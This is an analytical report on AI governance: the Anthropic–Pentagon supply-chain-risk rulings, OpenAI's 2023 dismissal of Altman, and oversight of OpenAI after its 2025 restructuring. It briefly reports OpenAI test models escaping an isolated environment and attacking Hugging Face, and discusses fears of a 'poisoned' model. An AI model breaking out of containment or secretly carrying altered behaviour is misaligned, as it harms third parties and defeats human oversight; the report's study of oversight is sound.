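|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation | The department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
| Main cause of the action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | None before the penalties, which violated due process | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
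| Result | Unlawful retaliation, and a breach of the statute | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Both courts relied on much the same timeline to decide why the government acted. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in a passage reprinted by Reason, noted that the department had kept buying from Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic finally refused the clause.

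Lin noted that the two restrictions were just as old. The department had granted a top-secret clearance while they were in force, and the record does not mention a supply chain risk until after the press had reported the dispute. The government also told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

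The timing doesn't show whether the government was responding to the rejected clause or to the criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. The scale of the response is better evidence. The refusal could explain why the department stopped using Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop or why defence contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The majority's account is at least plausible for the narrower exclusion, which was all the D.C. Circuit was reviewing, but Lin's explanation seems much stronger for the announcements of 27 February.

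The courts also disagreed about how risky Claude was. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute had arisen over using Claude in an overseas military operation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

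Lin gave much less weight to two similar incidents. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had asked a defence software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The government identified no attempt to interfere, and Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to it.

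By then the government had stopped arguing before Lin that Anthropic could shut Claude down mid-operation, and argued instead that a future version might already be "poisoned" when it arrived. This is a real worry with any large model, because nobody can fully inspect one. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as saying at the hearing, "This is a fundamental black box." But the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than rival models. Only the department's loss of trust set Anthropic apart, and an official could lose trust in any supplier that disagreed with the department.

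The disagreement comes partly from differences in the statutes' wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. The 2018 Act makes the government's case easier because it refers to "any person" and includes manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats.

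Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, in her view, the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it punished speech. In May she had told the lawyers that the case looked like "a spectacular overreach" and that there was no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The best argument for the department holds even if Anthropic is not malicious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's order allows, but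 a weaker reason to bar the supplier from civilian agencies.

### What the government may still do

Because the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction stops agencies from carrying out Trump's wider ban and blocks the secondary boycott, but any agency may still use ordinary procurement to end its dealings with Anthropic. Lin also rejected one of Anthropic's claims, holding that the company had not shown that Trump's order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

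In practice, Anthropic has lost one department as a customer rather than the whole government. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) records that at a July hearing the government's lawyer said the department would finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. Anthropic's lawyer said that most agencies had kept working with the company and that two had paused contracts.

Some contractors may stop using Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon, though Hegseth had no authority to order that. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for unrelated work breaks no rule, but dropping it is easier than proving to the Pentagon that the two kinds of work never mix.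 The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

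### Dealing with companies one at a time

While one part of the government was removing Anthropic's products, others were asking for more of them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside it could use the model. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (part of the Department of War) had begun to deploy it.

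Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also shows how unevenly officials can treat one company when each agency makes its own arrangements.

Rival developers again got different treatment. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, and outsiders can't easily check his claim. The January instruction was public and applied to every supplier of AI services, but it is much harder to find out what each supplier agreed to and what it received in return.

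Informal requests about releases are just as hard to compare. A developer that receives one has to guess the consequences of refusing, though since February 2026 it has had at least one example to go by.

### Was this capture?

The pressure did not change Anthropic's position on the two restrictions, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that it reached the board. Anthropic dropped most of its other limits during the negotiations, but this was before Hegseth's ultimatum, and suppliers often make such concessions to large customers. Its directors were also unusually well placed to refuse. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they could lawfully weigh its mission against billions in revenue, and trustees with no financial stake in the company choose most of the directors.

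The original demand looks like ordinary procurement. The "any lawful use" clause was public and applied to all suppliers. Whether or not the clause was wise, it also served a recognisable public interest in civilian and military control over military decisions.

The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal went beyond ordinary procurement. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply the department, then tried to cut it off from private customers over whom the department had no authority. Anthropic saw the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Officials singled out Anthropic for a technical risk that they admitted all comparable models share. If Lin is right about the motive, the measures mainly served officials who wanted to make an example of a critic.

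This was an attempt at coercion that fell short of capture because Anthropic did not comply. The courts helped the company hold out, since Lin's first order came less than a month after the designation, before most of the predicted losses had occurred. A company with less cash, or one that sold mainly to the Pentagon, might have given in before any judge ruled.

The effect on other developers is harder to measure. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. A developer might also quietly rewrite its usage policy to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, and no court record would show the change. If it keeps the new policy only for fear of reprisal, the government will have gained lasting influence over the company without threatening it.

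## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had clear legal authority to do so, and no shareholder could outvote them. But under pressure from employees, investors and one very large supplier, none of whom had a vote, they agreed by the following Tuesday night to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal were leaving the board. Anthropic's leaders, by contrast, later refused a government ultimatum and stayed in charge.

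### Six directors, four votes

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial subsidiary, and investors and staff had claims on the subsidiary's profits. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting.

Three of the six directors worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

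Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so the board had shrunk from nine members to six, and the votes needed to remove Altman had fallen from five to four. Sutskever had been considering removing him for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025.

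Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted for removal. All four votes were needed, since a single refusal would have left the board tied at three to three. The majority was also fragile. In October Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If she had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, there would have been only three votes for dismissal.

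The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

### Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday evening the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and announced the decision at once. OpenAI (2023) gave a single reason, without an example: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said had hindered the directors' work.

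Murati phoned Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to stay on as president. Fortune's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. The head of research and a few other researchers also left.

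By Saturday evening, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him from OpenAI.

That weekend, OpenAI's directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever strongly opposed the idea and remembers Toner as the most supportive director. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong about the other directors' support. Both agree that a call took place, and Sutskever says the idea was dropped very quickly.

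Executives also warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible as a statement about a charity, because OpenAI's mission was for advanced AI to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

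On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, the board's choice as interim chief, was by then trying to rehire Altman. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman, Brockman and key members of their team.

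By Monday, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors did. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Nadella told interviewers that OpenAI's governance had to change, and said that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

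The board kept its legal power after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes. Nobody could appoint a new board without them, which helps to explain why Altman did not get everything he wanted.

Under the deal announced late on 21 November, Altman became chief executive again, but neither he nor Brockman returned to the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also accepted an investigation. When the new board formally took over on 29 November, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on it.

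### Why the votes were not enough

A board can dismiss a chief executive with a single majority vote, but the dismissal will last only if employees keep working for the successor and someone keeps supplying the computers and money. OpenAI's directors had no control over whether either would happen.

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for a commercial licence to its technology and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing. By 2023 Microsoft's investment had reached $13 billion. According to an internal OpenAI memo from 2019, investors also had to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, by a majority weighted by contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The merger with Anthropic would therefore probably have needed Microsoft's consent.

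None of these rights covered the choice of directors or chief executive. The messages GeekWire describes contain no threat to cut off computing, and Microsoft may not have needed one because it could keep using OpenAI's technology whatever happened to OpenAI. Nadella made roughly this point at Musk's trial when asked about his earlier remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He testified that he meant the technology, which would not disappear if OpenAI imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

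The employees had a lot of money at stake that week. OpenAI paid them partly in profit participation units, which give holders a share of future profits but are hard to turn into cash. Investors were about to buy some of these units at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* estimated that key employees would each hold units worth over $10 million, and assumed that the board had ended the sale. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

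Resigning would normally have meant giving up much of this wealth, but Microsoft's plan could have changed that. According to Siegler, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Nadella and Altman that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and more than $30 million per employee. Staff who signed the letter may not have known the figure, but they knew that one of the richest companies in the world was offering to hire their leaders.

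Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By Friday night, two days before Microsoft's public offer, a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign, according to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Some presumably admired Altman, some resented a decision that nobody would explain, and some may have signed because their colleagues had. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way".

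Microsoft was under pressure as well. Nadella said in a deposition that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to competitors, and that hiring them was not his preferred choice. So the staff's threat to leave probably defeated the board, and Microsoft contributed by making it easy to leave and the threat believable.

### Choosing the new directors

Microsoft also had a say in choosing the new directors. On Tuesday Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask about possible candidates. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported her name after the court released an unredacted copy of the messages in May 2026. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann,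 a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

Musk's lawyers presented the messages as proof that Microsoft influenced a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, and Microsoft did not always get what it wanted. Smith called Summers "too risky" and Altman asked whether Microsoft could "live with it", and Summers joined the board.

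GeekWire's phrase "a shadow veto" therefore seems a little strong for Microsoft's role, but Microsoft was screening candidates for the board of OpenAI, its customer, and turning some down for its own business reasons. The directors who still held the legal power were not in the thread.

### Was safety a reason?

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster comes to a close*, 2024).

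WilmerHale concluded that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that worries about "product safety" or security had not led to the decision, and neither had the speed of OpenAI's work, the state of its finances or what it had told investors and customers. It also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, but that the board had rushed, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

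That finding does not clear Altman of the accusations or show that the directors were wrong, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust even when it is not obliged to. The new board nevertheless declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

The review is also limited as evidence because the two directors who commissioned it got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders have seen only OpenAI's summary. Sutskever, who had more reason than most to complain, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either director's independence, though he felt too far removed to judge the investigation.

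Safety matters more in the accounts of several people involved. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner and McCauley both testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning", while Toner, who was used to knowing little, thought it showed that the procedures for decisions affecting the mission were inadequate. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

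Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, though he had probably not emailed the directors about that release. At the trial he blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Microsoft's executives saw a personal conflict. Scott wrote in an email on the Sunday of the crisis that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (excerpted in Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026).

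The most detailed safety allegation is also rather weak. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. Sutskever had relied on Murati for this, and under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had been for or against it.

Murati's testimony supports the broader complaint about Altman's honesty. In a recording played at the trial, she said he had told one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by criticising its chief executive.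 However, Musk's side chose many of the now-public documents to help its case.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. No good evidence has emerged that a dangerous product or a laboratory discovery led to the dismissal. But directors whose main duty was to a safety mission said they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and a board in that position cannot judge whether the next model is safe. Safety was therefore probably an indirect reason for the dismissal, and WilmerHale's wording about "product safety" does not rule this out.

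### Where the board was weak

Some of the board's problems were years old, and others it created in a weekend.

- **Unfilled seats.** Three vacancies had made the dismissal possible with four votes. They also left a small board that Sutskever called inexperienced "in board matters".
- **A chief executive on the body that supervised him.** Altman and Brockman held a third of the seats, so the others met behind their backs and never heard Altman's side. Altman has been on the board again since March 2024.
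- **Dependence on managers for information.** Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. The memo repeated what she had told him about several colleagues, and he did not check it with them because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."
- **No prepared successor.** Murati had less than a day's notice, and within two days she was working to bring Altman back. OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday morning and Sunday night.
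- **No public explanation.** The directors never added an example to their statement about candour. Nadella testified that he could not get a specific reason from them even in private.

The last two probably did the most damage, and they were connected. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, and if she had stood by it in public as interim chief executive, she might have persuaded at least some of the staff to wait. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation, so the directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati and others. As a result, employees heard a detailed case for Altman and almost nothing against him.

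A stronger legal position would not have fixed this. OpenAI's nonprofit can still appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, but Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that having the right to intervene is different from using it. Directors who remember November 2023 also know that using it may harm them.

### What a government could have done

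No government is known to have decided this dispute. Summers and the former congressman Will Hurd, who also helped to settle it, had both held public office, but neither was in government at the time. But a state could have used the same means of influence, some of which required few resources.

Before the vote, an official who wanted to keep Altman would have needed to persuade one of the four directors who favored removing him. After Sutskever switched sides, persuading one more would have left the remaining directors split two to two and unable to act.

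A government could also have put pressure on OpenAI's board without contacting the directors or the company. Microsoft sells a lot of software and computing to the US government, so officials could have pressured Nadella through contracts unrelated to AI. If they wanted the dismissal to stand, they could have discouraged Microsoft's job offer, which would have made resigning look much riskier to the staff. If they wanted Altman back, they could have hinted at an investigation that would delay the share sale until he returned.

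A government would have found the job offer harder to copy. Few governments could promise $25 billion to 770 people over a weekend, and a legislature would normally have to approve the money. But an official could have vetted the new directors without spending anything, just by joining the text thread or phoning someone in it.

Some official involvement would have been proper. State attorneys general supervise charities, so one could have asked openly, in court if necessary, whether the directors were serving the nonprofit's purpose. A private suggestion from an official about who should sit on the board would have been much closer to capture, especially if the new directors knew they owed their seats to that official.

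Microsoft's part in choosing the board stayed mostly hidden for more than two years and came out only because Musk sued. The lawsuit produced a large number of private messages, and none shows any sign of a government. Given how many there are, that is fairly good evidence that no government was involved, though it is weaker evidence that none was involved by phone.

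## Who can overrule OpenAI's management since the 2025 restructuring

The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. A restructuring in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control and confirmed that one of its committees can halt a model release. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI also made promises that the attorneys general of California and Delaware can hold it to. Management therefore answers to more people than in 2023. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would often have to reverse their own decisions.

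### A quarter of the shares and every appointment

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held a 26% stake when the restructuring closed, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

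The foundation's right to appoint directors comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, and would be the same if it owned only 5% of the company. Its stake probably shrank in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who have criticised the restructuring, estimates that the foundation now owns about 22% if investors received only new shares.

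Only the foundation can appoint directors of the commercial company, but other shareholders may also be able to remove them. *Not For Private Gain* described the foundation's right to remove directors as non-exclusive.

OpenAI's finance chief told staff in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. A month earlier, OpenAI had added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible listing. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not end the foundation's control, because the foundation keeps its Class N shares until its own board decides to give them up. Investors could still press the foundation's directors to give up those shares, or to weaken the rights attached to them, in return for a better price.

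### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring. Kathy Jennings of Delaware legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Rob Bonta of California supervises charities with assets in the state. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) is the more detailed of the two states' texts, with 28 clauses.

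| Clause | What OpenAI and the state agreed |
|---|---|
| 1, 6 | Both headquarters stay in California, as far as the directors' duties allow, and the foundation uses its assets there for its charitable purpose |
| 2 | The foundation alone appoints the commercial directors, and can remove them, while it holds the Class N shares |
| 3–5 | Both bodies have the same mission, the company publishes the OpenAI Charter, and foundation directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public |
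| 7 | The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, create most kinds of shares that vote for directors, or make certain other changes |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission |
| 9–11 | The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, has an approval right over the company's safety-related actions, and can halt releases; its chair stays off the company's board |
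| 12 | OpenAI keeps working to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| 13 | The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the foundation's board |
| 15–16 | Most of the company's directors are independent, and only independent directors sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees |
| 17 | The company publishes a report on its mission every year |
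| 18 | Foundation directors are available to meet the attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
| 19–20 | The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of certain major changes, and can hire experts at the foundation's expense |
| 21 | Directors who sit on both boards take yearly training in their duties |
| 22–28 | The attorney general does not object to the restructuring but reserves all rights; a San Francisco court hears disputes; the agreement ends only if both sides consent |

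Delaware's published list covers much of the same ground, and entitles its attorney general to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

California's attorney general receives much information about OpenAI that the public does not. OpenAI must hand over the contract that gives the committee its approval right, and must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The attorney general must also get 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move out of California.

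An attorney general who objects during that notice period has no veto and must go to court. The memorandum sets no fines and gives the state no power to appoint or dismiss anyone. Some of the promises would also be hard to enforce, because OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" matter and its board decides which of its own members are independent. It would be much easier to prove that OpenAI had skipped a notice or left a seat unfilled.

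### Could a state official misuse this?

The restructuring conditions give two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, legal power over OpenAI. By most tests, this arrangement does not look like government capture, because the text of California's conditions is public and an independent court hears disputes. The conditions bind only OpenAI, but this is reasonable because state charity law applies to the nonprofit that controls it.

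California's demands do less well on the test of whose interest they serve. The memorandum's preamble covers at length the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and the first clause keeps the company's headquarters there. Neither has much to do with whether AI benefits humanity. While reviewing a charity, the state also bargained for something its voters would like, though this is a mild case and the clause is public.

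Serious misuse would more likely happen in private. The 21-day period starts only when the attorney general has all the material facts, and the attorney general can ask for more. Shortly before a merger, when every week of delay is expensive, an official could keep calling the notice incomplete and suggest at a quarterly meeting that OpenAI drop an unrelated lawsuit against the state. OpenAI could ask a judge to step in, but might find it cheaper to agree. The discussions at these meetings are not public.

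The opposite failure seems at least as likely. A state that values the company's jobs may be slow to sue it.

The conditions could also slow a federal attempt to take control. If federal officials persuaded OpenAI to create a new class of shares that elected directors, the foundation would have to approve it in writing. If the change also weakened the Class N rights, California would have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit. A gift of 5% of the ordinary shares, which Altman suggested in July 2026, would probably trigger neither safeguard. An Act of Congress, such as the bill backed by Bernie Sanders, could override all the conditions.

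### One release, three places to say no

When OpenAI has a new model ready, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. The group can advise against a release but cannot prevent one. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. Finally, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

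The committee had much less power when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release a model or can release it unless the committee objects in time. California's memorandum refers to "an effective approval right" in one clause and to a power to halt releases in another. The difference matters a great deal because the committee's directors are part-time. If they are too busy to act, the first rule would block the release and the second would allow it. The contract that would settle this is not public. As of September 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, did not reflect the committee's power to halt releases. The company had last updated it in April 2025.

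There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that management had never pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Because management accepted these delays, they do not show what would happen if the committee tried to stop a release that management badly wanted.

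The committee's power to halt releases also could not prevent the worst safety incident of 2026, because the models involved were still being tested. In July, these OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. The committee's authority extends to safety practices during development, so it could have demanded changes earlier if it had known of the problem. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation.

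Like the directors in 2023, the committee depends on managers for information. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But if the company and the foundation disagree about what support the foundation needs, the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide, so the foundation's directors are partly to blame if the committee has no staff.

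Outsiders also don't know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Knowing this would be especially useful because a government could ask for looser safeguards in such a contract.

### Nine people on both boards

According to its announcements up to September 2026, the foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them also make up the company's board: Altman, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, Vélez and Vince. The other two, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sit only on the foundation's board and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

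As chair of the safety committee, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives whatever the company's directors receive, including any extra material on safety. This is useful because he can hear the commercial arguments without owing a duty to the company's shareholders.

If a majority of the whole foundation board has to agree, as few as six of its eleven directors could replace every director of the company, and all six could be people who sit on both boards. Under Delaware's default quorum, four votes would be enough at a meeting that only six directors attended, unless the foundation's bylaws set a stricter rule.

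Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who serve only on the foundation's board, can overturn a decision that the company's board approved by five votes to four. If they join the four dissenters and nobody changes sides, the foundation's board would oppose the decision by six to five. Before Christiano arrived, the same split would have produced a five-five tie, and the decision would have stood. If the company's board is more united, the foundation can overrule it only if some directors reverse their earlier votes.

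The committee is easier to influence. It had four members after the restructuring, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, and Kolter was the only one who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano's arrival makes five if nobody has left. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to halt a model, and a government that wanted the model released would need to win over the other three. A majority of the foundation's board could probably also change the committee's membership. California's memorandum requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but not to its membership.

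Critics doubt that the foundation would use any of these powers against the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. That is slightly overstated, since the nonprofit did briefly dismiss Altman. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, made the more modest point to Stokel-Walker that, for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

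*Not For Private Gain* counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, the minimum needed for a majority. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, and Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Vélez and Vince have weaker ties. They run banks that buy OpenAI's products, which gives them less reason to want a risky release. But banks need the goodwill of their regulators, so a government could pressure these two directors without contacting OpenAI.

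### Paul Christiano's two posts

The foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the safety committee on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) reported that he was joining both boards and that he "served" at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which suggests he had left. But *OpenAI新任董事会高官* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that he headed the centre and was keeping that post.

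The OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes Christiano as a current senior technical adviser at the centre, not its head, and as an observer on the company's board. A footnote adds that he will recuse himself as an adviser from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. He therefore held both posts when he joined, but had promised to step back from the government work that conflicted most with his new role.

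The promise is sensibly broad, because if Christiano had withdrawn only from tests of OpenAI's models, he might still have seen confidential results about its competitors. However, it covers only his work for the government. The announcement does not mention any recusal at OpenAI, so Christiano could be advising on how to respond to his other employer if the committee discusses the government's tests or its requests for changes to a model.

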